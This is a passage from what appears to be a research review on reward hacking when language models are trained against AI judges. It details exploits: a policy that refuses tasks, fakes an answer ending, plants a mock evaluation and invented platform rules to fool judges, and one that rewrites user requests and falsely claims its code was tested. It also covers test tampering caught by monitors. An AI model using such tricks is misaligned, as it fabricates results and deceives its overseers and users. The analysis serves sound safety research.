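| High | 982 | 89.3 | Strongest on average |

Policies also took longer to get high training scores from the medium-effort judge than from the low-effort one, as expected if extra reasoning blocks some of the easier exploits.

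However, the judges differed in more than the length of their reasoning. The high-effort judge learned from the gold judge's most thorough reasoning, so it was also the closest copy of the model that later graded the policies. The low-effort judge had fewer training examples, about 125,000 compared with 164,000, because the researchers kept only cases where the gold judge reached the same verdict at low effort as at high effort. Giving one trained judge several token budgets would have isolated the effect of thinking time. This experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from thinking longer and how much from resembling the grader. For the same reason, it provides limited evidence about how judge compute should grow with optimization pressure.

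### How the policy earned its high scores

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. In one example from step 1,100, a user asks for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy refuses, says that platform rules forbid this kind of text, and offers help with other things.

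The output then continues with text meant for the judge. A line suggests that the answer has ended, and an apparent evaluation follows, which calls the refusal correct and well explained. The policy then writes out supposed platform rules that prohibit exactly what this user requested, and repeats several times that the request breaks them.

The gold judge gave this output a 9. In its chain of thought, it treated the invented rules as real, concluded that a refusal was therefore the right response, and noted that the answer contained exactly what it should. It also considered whether the output contained adversarial content and decided that it did not.

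Most of the judge's reasoning would be sound if the rules were genuine. The mistake came earlier, when the judge treated part of the answer as part of its instructions. Zaremba and colleagues listed the ability to tell the two apart as one condition for a model to respond safely under attack. Extra reasoning can help a judge apply a rule correctly, but here the policy had written the rule, so applying it correctly only helped the policy.

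Changing the judge's instructions didn't solve the problem. The researchers altered the format, content and structure of its prompt, described the trick specifically, and added rules to the system message, which a model is supposed to prioritize over the text it reads. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b to follow this priority and resist planted instructions, but it still failed to detect the pattern after several such attempts.

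*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports one element of the same strategy in a model trained to predict what an AI agent would observe after taking an action. With a language model as judge, the policy learned to add statements that an operation had succeeded and that every field was correct, and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. The developers then based part of the reward on exact checks, so that added praise earned no reward where the correct output was fully determined. Open-ended requests offer fewer opportunities for such checks, although a program could easily have detected the missing essay by counting words.

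### Fooling GPT-4.1 as well

The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. Liu and colleagues tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. They used GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, as the judge. The prompts differed from those in training, and the policy had learned from scores for single answers, not comparisons. The policy still scored 89.6% on the benchmark's 250 creative writing prompts. Llama 4 Maverick, a newer and much larger model from the developer of the policy's base model, scored 13.8%.

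The policy scored only 39.1% on the other part of the benchmark, which has 500 hard prompts, including software and maths problems. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did not perform as well as the Llama policy. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the base models.

They then trained another Llama policy with a judge that compares answers directly. In a GRPO group of eight, an answer's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats:

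reward = comparisons won / 7

Eight answers form 28 pairs, so this requires far more judging than scoring each answer once. Training took about six times as long, and the researchers tried only one size of judge, with 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the reasoning version agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs and the non-reasoning version on 90.0%. Training again ended in severe reward hacking with the non-reasoning judge and in high gold scores with the reasoning judge. The second policy did even better on Arena-Hard. These are the scores in per cent, after the benchmark's usual adjustment for style:

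| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy, judge compares answers | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy, judge scores single answers | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge | 78.6 | 60.6 |

Without the adjustment, the policy trained on comparisons scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, ahead of every other model in the ranking.

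This policy did attempt the tasks, but it also rewrote them. In one example, a user asks for a Python script that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy provides a script and claims to have tested it. It then restates the user's request with extra demands, such as two exact headings and a particular final word, and gives an answer that meets all of them. The rest of the output is mostly repeated signals that the text has ended and assurances that the answer is perfect. GPT-4.1 treated the extra demands as the user's own and marked down the competing answer, a documented script with usage instructions, for ignoring them.

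On the hard prompts, the judge is instructed to write its own answer before it judges the others, but on creative writing it isn't. This might be one reason the refusing policy did so much worse on the hard prompts, though the two parts also use different tasks and baseline models. Zhou tested a similar step in grade-school maths. A judge asked to recompute the solution while checking it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, but the same judge accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first, even though it could see the policy's answer.

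The screenshot example shows how a policy can get around this safeguard. GPT-4.1 wrote its own answer first, but it followed the invented demands and reproduced the policy's script almost word for word. It then found that the policy's answer matched its own. GPT-4.1 even copied a call to a screenshot function that does not seem to exist in the video library the script uses, so the script would probably crash.

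Zhou's analysis explains why the order alone is not enough. If a judge produces its answer independently of the policy's and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate then has a ceiling:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems

If the judge copies its answer from the policy, that answer is not an independent check on the policy's output. Developers could restore that independence by having the judge answer before it sees the output. This works for a sum, but not for an essay, which has no single correct version to compare with.

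### Why some reasoning judges failed

Reasoning alone did not produce the high gold scores. Liu and colleagues trained two more reasoning judges with reinforcement learning only, skipping the stage in which a judge imitates the gold judge's chains of thought. These judges still reasoned before giving a score, but the policies trained against them got high training scores and low gold scores, much like policies trained against non-reasoning judges. An ordinary Qwen3-4B model that reasoned but had not been trained as a judge did little better. Its policies' training scores rose quickly, while their gold scores showed only limited improvement.

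The researchers also had the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, write a list of specific criteria for each request. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters used these lists both in its own training and when scoring the policy. Its agreement with the gold judge rose, but the policies still hacked it.

Agreement with the gold judge did not predict any of this:

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of its policies |
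|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Rose |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Rose |
| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | Stayed low |

The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often than the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge did, but the policies trained against it still failed. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point in their agreement with the gold judge, yet training against them produced opposite results. Two judges can agree equally well with the gold judge on a fixed set of ordinary answers and still respond quite differently to a fake platform policy.

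Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential, and that supervising how a judge reasons may be better than supervising only its verdicts. This is plausible, since a judge that has learned which checks to make may apply them to unfamiliar answers. But imitating the gold judge's reasoning also passes on its mistakes. If gpt-oss-120b tends to accept rules that appear inside an answer as valid, a judge trained on its chains of thought may well learn to do the same.

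### Real protection or a shared flaw?

The results could mean that reasoning protected the judges for a while, and only an unusually elaborate exploit succeeded. They could also mean that the distilled judges were no harder to exploit, and the policy ended up with an exploit that the gold judge couldn't detect. Gupta and Joshi favour the second reading, describing the reasoning judges as having moved the hacking to the gold judge.

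A simple calculation shows why the gold judge's scores can't decide between them. Each judge's average score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus that judge's bias, so

training score − gold score = training judge's bias − gold judge's bias

The true quality cancels out, so an error that both judges share doesn't show up, just as in a panel. An essay that deserves a 9 and a refusal that deserves a 0 look identical if both judges give each a 9.

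For the same reason, the gold judge can only detect exploits that don't work on it. Distillation made the training judges more like the gold judge, which removes some of the exploits that work only on the training judges but none of those that work on both. With fewer exploits of the first kind available, a policy trained to maximize reward is more likely to end up with one that works on both, which also raises its gold score.

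Several findings fit both readings. Longer reasoning was associated with better gold scores, but also with closer imitation of the gold judge. Distillation was necessary, perhaps because it taught good checks or because it passed on shared errors. The benchmark result also leaves it unclear where the flaw lies, because GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer and the researchers did not report results from Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge. They preferred GPT-4.1 because its results were more stable and reproducible.

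Zhou's maths experiments suggest that judges can share flaws more widely than that. After a policy had trained on its own verdicts, judges that weren't used in its training also accepted more of its wrong answers. The share rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a Qwen judge 3.5 times the size of the policy. Exact answers were available, so the accepted answers were known to be wrong. However, the study suppressed the policies' reasoning, and the exploit was a convincing wrong solution instead of a refusal.

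The second reading fits the end of training much better. The Llama policy refused to do what users asked, yet two capable judges rated it among the best models available. A user would be better off with the original Llama model. The sudden acceleration after step 700 also looks more like the policy discovering a trick than like an 8-billion-parameter model suddenly learning to write well, although Liu and colleagues do not report when these refusals first appeared.

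The first reading still has some support from the earlier steps. Exploits that the gold judge could recognize worked on the non-reasoning judges but apparently not on the larger distilled judges, even though the policy was trained against them for the whole run. The larger judges must have rejected a range of these tricks, or at least not rewarded them for long. The smallest reasoning judge offers cleaner evidence. Its policies peaked higher and declined less than those of its non-reasoning counterpart, and because the decline showed in the gold judge's scores, they had probably not yet found an exploit that fooled that judge completely. But distillation may explain that difference too.

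So the only protection that can be established is against exploits that gpt-oss-120b can detect. This may be useful in a short training run, but in a long one it can leave developers worse informed than a non-reasoning judge would. A check by the gold judge would have given them reason to stop training against a non-reasoning judge, but it gave them reason to continue training against the distilled judge.

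### When the gold judge can be fooled

The simulations of Gao and colleagues define the gold judge's scores as the truth, so an output it rates highly counts as good, even if it looks odd to a person. By that standard, the distilled reasoning judges at Meta and Yale succeeded. They failed only when the researchers read the outputs and applied a standard from outside the simulation.

A result of this kind may not reflect real quality. A gold judge is usually chosen because it is larger and more accurate than the training judge, but it can still make the same errors. Raychev and colleagues had this problem with their repetitive stories. Gupta and Joshi list protecting the reference judge from hacking as an open problem.

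Some experiments reduce the risk by using other kinds of reference. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel and found no growing exploitation of their stronger training judge, gpt-oss-120b. The difference may be partly due to the study's checklists, which gave the policy less freedom than a single overall score does. Members of a panel can also share a flaw, so their agreement would not have been enough to rule out exploitation by the Llama policy.

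Tasks with known answers avoid the problem. Wang compared policies trained on judges' verdicts with policies trained by the same recipe on correct answers. With correct answers as the reward, the larger policy's accuracy on new maths problems rose by 5.4 points. With a judge as the reward, no combination of judge and policy averaged a gain of more than 4 points at any stage, although the judges accepted more and more answers. Since the recipe could improve the larger policy, the training method alone doesn't explain the lack of clear progress under the judges. The comparison is less informative for the smaller policy, which made no clear gain even when trained on correct answers.

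### Evidence that could separate the two readings

Liu and colleagues inspected many outputs themselves but did not collect human ratings, and nobody seems to have published a replication. Their paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, links to no judges, policies or datasets and has no substantive replies in its comments. So other researchers would have to repeat the training to examine the outputs in bulk.

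Some useful checks would need only the saved outputs. Researchers could count the refusals at each checkpoint and see whether they became more common when the gold score rose sharply. They could also delete everything after the false ending and rescore the rest with the gold judge. If a refusal's score falls from 9 to 1 without its invented rules, those rules were responsible for the high score. Where users asked for a minimum length or a particular format, a short program could check whether the outputs complied.

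Changing the teacher would test whether the protection comes from reasoning or from imitation. One judge could learn from the chains of thought of gpt-oss-120b and another from those of an unrelated model, and each could then train a policy. If reasoning protects a judge, both policies should score well with both teachers. If the judges mainly inherit their teachers' weaknesses, each policy should score well with its own judge's teacher and badly with the other, which would be clear evidence that a judge and its teacher share a flaw. High scores from both teachers would be less conclusive, since the teachers could have the same weakness.

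It would also be useful to train a policy with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, using the same prompts and the same 0-to-9 scale. If the policy arrived at the same false rules, the weakness would not depend on the smaller judge. Comparing how long each policy took to find the exploit would also show whether the smaller judge's reasoning had delayed it.

Human ratings would be most informative for checkpoints from before step 700, when the gold scores were rising slowly and the policies may not yet have found the exploit. In a blind comparison, raters could judge answers from those checkpoints against answers from the starting model and from policies trained for equally long on non-reasoning judges. If raters preferred the policies trained on reasoning judges, those judges had supported some real learning before the exploit took over. If raters saw no improvement even at that stage, there would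 be little reason left to think that reasoning protected the judge.

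## Do other training experiments find the same protection?

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale found that policies trained against distilled reasoning judges kept getting high scores from the gold judge, but at least one of them had fooled that judge too. Other researchers have trained policies against judges and checked the results with panels of models, exact tests or known answers. Most of these experiments compare one judge model with another, so they can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of a better model. In the one experiment that switched reasoning on and off in the same judges, reasoning helped one judge and hurt another.

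### A weak and a strong judge with the same checklists

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained policies to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. The judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was

reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria

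In one medical and one science run, the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the other two, it was gpt-oss-120b, the reasoning model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge. All four policies started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reference was a panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), none of which was used in training. On answers from the starting model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both domains.

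Every 25 training steps, the training judge and the panel graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions. The researchers then looked at the newly credited criteria, which the training judge accepted at this checkpoint but not at the one before:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject the same four, the exploitation rate is 40%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member agrees with the judge, so the measure is conservative.

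With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in the medical run and from 63% to 75% in the science run. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies got better scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

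The exploitation rate can be above zero even when the policy exploits nothing, because a judge that makes random mistakes will newly credit some criteria by accident at every checkpoint, and the panel will reject many of them. The rate can also rise as real improvements run out, because mistakes then make up a larger share of the new credits. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, though, the policy did get worse. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

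The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as gpt-oss-120b. In 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer implied but never stated or supported, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one.

Reasoning may well have helped, because a judge that reads more carefully should make fewer mistakes of this sort, but the two judges also differ in size, age, training and price. GPT-4o-mini did some reasoning too, since the prompt asked both judges to explain each verdict before giving it. Each setting had only one training run. Comparing gpt-oss-120b at low and high reasoning effort would have been a much better test.

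The panel may also sometimes be wrong when it unanimously rejects something that gpt-oss-120b accepted, because its members are individually about as accurate as gpt-oss-120b. On about 3,200 criteria that medical experts had labelled, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 on a measure that weighs passes and fails equally, and the three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, only about four points below gpt-oss-120b, so a modest difference between the two judges on fixed answers accompanied a large difference in training.

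The medical runs with gpt-oss-120b come close to training a policy directly against Liu and colleagues' gold judge, but they may have been too short to reveal a late exploit. They ended at about step 475, while the gold scores in Liu and colleagues' study only began to rise quickly at step 700 or later. However, a step may not involve the same number of answers in the two studies.

### When the checklist leaves something out

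A judge can apply a checklist correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare answers from the trained policy and the starting model, with and without the checklist. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

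The models also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is the content of the checklists. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. A policy can meet more of the inclusion criteria by writing more, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. This evidence is correlational, because nobody retrained the policy with more balanced checklists.

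The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the preference for the starting model. In comparisons without a checklist, the judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that the training had produced.

The stronger training judge, gpt-oss-120b, limited the loss of quality. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

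These results also weaken the evidence from HealthBench, the external medical benchmark on which the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b improved and kept its gains. HealthBench also uses checklists, and about three quarters of their weight is for including something in the answer. When the panel models judged answers to HealthBench questions without a checklist, they rated the trained policy slightly below the starting model (4.41 against 4.64).

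Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They let the policy write answers while it could see the checklist, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the checklist. The gap between the two probabilities shrank as the policy learned to meet the criteria without seeing them. The gap tracked the panel's scores closely in all four runs, and with GPT-4o-mini it stopped shrinking around when those scores peaked. With gpt-oss-120b it shrank until the end, even though the panel models preferred the starting model when they judged without a checklist. The measure can therefore show that a policy has stopped learning the checklist, but not that the checklist is a poor guide to quality.

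### The same judge with reasoning on and off

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used the judge differently, to detect reward hacking. Their main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, without a chain of thought, to solve programming problems. The reward came from running tests on the policy's code, but a deliberate loophole let the policy replace the tests with its own. If the judge flagged an answer as exploiting this loophole, the answer lost as much reward as passing the tests would earn.

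This design has two strengths that most of the other studies lack. The original tests always show whether a solution works, so the researchers didn't need a gold judge. They also ran every condition with ten different random seeds, which matters because hacking can start early in one run and late or never in another.

Four models served as judges: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Before training, each judged 85% to 92% of a fixed set of answers correctly. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 performed almost identically, with accuracies of 86% and 85%, and each caught 67% of the hacks. Yet policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%, barely more than the untrained policy. Judges that rank higher on a public index of model capability generally lost less accuracy during training, but Wong and colleagues acknowledge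 that four judges are too few to establish a trend.

The researchers then turned on reasoning for two of the judges, which had previously answered with only a number from 0 to 10. Qwen3 235B could now write up to 1,024 tokens before giving its score, and GLM 5.1 up to 2,048. Measured over the last 20 training steps, reasoning made Qwen3 235B more accurate and GLM 5.1 less accurate. An automated analysis of the policies' answers found that several features that had misled Qwen3 235B misled it less when it reasoned. Some features seemed to mislead GLM 5.1 more when it reasoned.

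So reasoning alone is not a reliable defence, at least for judges that have no special training and can write only one or two thousand tokens. This is consistent with the Meta and Yale experiment, where reasoning judges gave little protection unless they had learned from the gold judge's chains of thought.

In two other tasks, reasoning made almost no difference to the static accuracy of Qwen3 235B. Accuracy went from 64.9% to 64.7% on medical conversations, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong guess. On short biographies, where the hack was to invent facts, it went from 58.1% to 60.2%, but that test had only 93 examples. The original judge did nothing to stop hacking on the biography task, but a more capable judge with a lower threshold for flagging answers, combined with easier training examples, cut the hacking rate by 86 percentage points. The choice of judge and the threshold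 were both critical.

### Errors that a policy can learn

Wong and colleagues also built artificial judges for the programming task by flipping a random share of the correct labels. The policy can't learn to exploit these errors because they follow no pattern. Artificial judges with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate, both at preventing hacking and at letting the policy improve.

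A short calculation shows what the policy gains by hacking. Code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and a flag costs 3. If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time and the judge is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are

hack: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts earn more reward, so training should favour them. Qwen3 235B's overall accuracy of 86% is close to 90%, but it caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest answers. By the same calculation, a hack earns about 1.48 and an honest attempt about 1.45, so hacking is rewarded as well as honest work even before the policy has learned anything about the judge. Some of the artificial judge's advantage therefore comes from catching more hacks, not from the randomness of its errors.

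The artificial judge with 70% accuracy allows a fairer comparison. Before training, it caught about as many hacks as the real judge, Qwen3 235B, and wrongly flagged far more honest answers, so it would be expected to do worse. It did about as well, which suggests that the real judge's errors did extra harm because the policy could learn them. Matching the real judge is still a weak result, because most of the policies trained with the real judge ended up hacking.

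This is bad news for voting as a defence, because repeated votes from one judge mainly remove its random errors.

Even perfect labels sometimes failed to prevent hacking. In one condition, Wong and colleagues used the correct labels to drop hacked answers from training instead of penalizing them, and hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. The labels covered only successful hacks, so failed attempts and correct solutions that also tampered with the tests stayed in the training data and sustained the behaviour. A more accurate judge would not fix this, because the rule defined hacking too narrowly.

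### Judges that check maths answers

Judging maths is easier, because the judge is often given the correct answer and only has to decide whether the policy's answer matches it. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a simple program as the first check, and sent the judge only the answers that the program rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions as a reference. Its labels had agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a separate sample.

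The table shows the judges used and the policy's best average score across six maths benchmarks. The policy reached 55.0% with the program alone.

| Judge | Writes out reasoning | Trained to check answers | Hacked in training | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | No | No | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | Yes | Yes | Yes | 55.6 |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | Yes | Yes | No | 57.0 |
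| xVerify-3B | No | Yes | No | Not reported |

Of the three judges that wrote out their reasoning, one was exploited during training and two were not. The one judge that didn't reason wasn't exploited either, so written reasoning doesn't distinguish the judge that failed from the others. Huang and colleagues recommend judges that give a direct verdict, but only one training run supports that advice, and it used a larger judge than the other runs did. General-Verifier accepted several kinds of planted tricks 18% to 29% of the time, but the policy trained against it didn't exploit them.

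The fine-tuned judge also failed on other data. On a second set of maths problems, its scores diverged from GPT-4o's at step 400, and the final policy scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 when only the program checked answers. On general science questions, the scores diverged after about 200 steps. That policy scored 35.9 on a hard science test, slightly below its 36.4 before training, while training with General-Verifier raised the score to 45.0.

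Fine-tuning may have removed some of the protection that reasoning gave. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model partly to stop it from overthinking and make its output more concise, so the judge that failed probably reasoned less than the original. Its prompt also included the question, which the original judge didn't see, but the question alone can't be the cause, since General-Verifier and xVerify saw it too. Shorter reasoning could explain the failure, but so could anything else the model learned from its 20,000 fine-tuning examples. The difference between the two judges seems real. When Lyu and colleagues retrained policies against both on hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

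Wang tested judges with no reasoning at all. They saw a maths problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and replied with a single yes or no. With the smallest policy, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted late in training fell steeply with the judge's size:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% |
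| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27% | 89% |

A better model can thus be much harder to fool without any extra reasoning, so the gap between GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b may not be due to reasoning. Size alone doesn't explain how easily a judge is fooled either, because the three largest judges differ widely. Even the best of them accepted almost half of the wrong answers by the end.

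Zhou emphasizes a judge's independence more than its capability. This is compatible with Wang's finding that larger judges were fooled less often, because those judges still gave their verdicts without first working out their own answers.

### Comparing the experiments

The table includes the study of creative writing by Raychev and colleagues, which also compared judges with and without reasoning.

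| Study | What differed between judges | Was reasoning isolated? | Reference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Reasoning, size, training method | Partly; the reasoning judges also learned from the gold judge's reasoning | gpt-oss-120b | High gold scores with distilled reasoning judges, but the policy examined most closely had fooled the reference |
| Raychev and colleagues | Reasoning, size | Partly; the two kinds of judge had different training | A 32B judge without reasoning | Lower peaks in most settings and larger declines with reasoning |
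| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b | No | Panel of three models | Much less exploitation of the stronger judge |
| Wong and colleagues | Four models, two of them with reasoning on and off | Yes | Exact tests | Reasoning helped one judge and hurt the other |
| Huang and colleagues | Model, fine-tuning, reasoning | No | GPT-4o, with known answers | One of three reasoning judges hacked; the direct judge was not |
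| Wang | Size and model family | No judge reasoned | Known answers | Larger judges in a family fooled less, but none was safe |

The result most favourable to reasoning comes from the study whose reference was fooled. The only experiment that isolated the effect of reasoning used exact tests and found no consistent benefit. But it covered just two judges and one kind of programming hack, so it can't rule out a benefit for open-ended tasks or for judges trained to reason about them.

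Model references are a problem even when they come from different developers. Wong and colleagues took policies from three of the runs with Qwen3 235B and showed their answers to the other three judges, which had not been used in that training. Accuracy fell by 43% for Qwen3 235B, 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. These estimates are rough because they come from only three runs.

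Part of each fall in accuracy comes from the mix of answers rather than from learned deception. By the end of training most answers are hacks, and the judges miss hacks more often than they wrongly flag honest work. A batch of only hacks would lower Qwen3 235B's accuracy from 86% to 67% even if the policy had learned nothing about the judge. The same change would lower Kimi K2.5's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, so most of its loss must come from what the policy learned while training against a different model. GLM 5.1 lost nearly as much as the others, although it had held up best when policies trained against it directly. A researcher using any of these three models as the gold judge would have missed many of the hacks.

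## Which of a judge's flaws does a policy find first?

The judges in these experiments had many flaws, and the policies exploited only some of them. The off-the-shelf judge that Huang and colleagues tested accepted several planted tricks, yet no policy in their experiments used them. Lyu and colleagues explain such cases with two rates that developers can measure before training. A policy can only learn a trick if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge sometimes accepts it. Multiplying these rates by the number of responses in a training step gives the trick's exposure:

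exposure = responses per step × share of responses using the trick × judge's false-positive rate for the trick

A trick's exposure is the number of rewards it earns per step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses per step. Suppose the judge accepts a trick 63% of the time. If the policy produces the trick in 1% of responses, its exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.63, or about 1.6 rewards per step. At 2% of responses, it is about 3.2.

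Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a more general reason why both rates matter. They show that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait, also describes how training changes a model's outputs. For a pattern that an answer either has or lacks, the equation reduces to

change in the pattern's share = current share × (w − 1)

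where w is the average factor by which an update multiplies the probability of answers with the pattern. If 2% of answers have the pattern and the update makes them 10% more likely, the share rises to 2.2%. A pattern with a share of zero can't grow, however much the judge likes it. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice a trick stays harmless if it doesn't turn up during the run.

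### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of worthless answer, including lone symbols, gibberish and bare claims of correctness. Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the patterns' combined exposure would have been below 0.03. The researchers therefore added the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated the rates so that every pattern appeared once at each rate. This separated how often the policy wrote a pattern from how often a judge accepted it.

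Lyu and colleagues then ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps each, with seven judges of 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. They used four of the judges on both hard and easy maths problems, in 24 runs, and the other three on hard problems, in nine runs. The remaining three runs were controls that used a policy without planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers that used it and that the judge accepted as correct rose, as a share of all test answers, by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

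Policies exploited their judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

In these runs, no policy exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. By that threshold, the trick in the example above would have been too rare to be exploited at 1% of responses, but could have been exploited at 2%. On hard problems, ten patterns had exposures above 1.92 but were not exploited. In nine of those cases, the policy instead exploited a pattern with higher exposure in the same run.

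Exposure also explains why the judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned was easier to exploit than the original, even though the original made more errors. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. With the original judge, the highest exposure passed 1.92 in only one of three runs on hard problems, and that was the only run in which the policy exploited the judge.

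The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three versions of the policy. Lyu and colleagues added six runs, each from its own starting policy, with two planted patterns that made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs for which exposure predicted a different order of exploitation than one of the two rates did alone. In one pair, the judge accepted the first pattern 61% of the time and the second 90% of the time, but the policy wrote the first about four to six times as often. The policy exploited the first pattern before the second, as exposure predicted. Exposure predicted the order correctly in all six runs.

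Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In three of the six runs, the other planted pattern took over later, although its exposure before training was between 0.89 and 1.46. Once most answers in a group use the first pattern, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate. GRPO then reinforces any pattern that the judge accepts more often, as long as the policy still produces it.

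### Why prompt difficulty matters

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. The judges were equally lenient on both sets, accepting 14.7% of the worthless answers in each.

An accepted trick received a larger group-normalized advantage on hard problems because the vulnerable judges accepted fewer answers there. Early in training, they accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems, and each accepted trick received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted about two thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8.

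Rejected attempts matter too, because they receive a negative advantage. If the judge accepts a share q of the policy's answers, the average advantage of a trick, counting both accepted and rejected attempts, is roughly

(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For a trick with a false-positive rate of 63%, this is about 0.99 when q is 22% and about −0.02 when q is 64%. Training would strongly reinforce the trick on the hard problems and slightly discourage it on the easy ones. A trick therefore spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. In a further run, exposure wrongly predicted that a pattern with a false-positive rate of 30% would win. The judge accepted 26% of all answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage and its use stayed flat.

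The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of datasets, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the contrast.

### Biases that coincide with good answers

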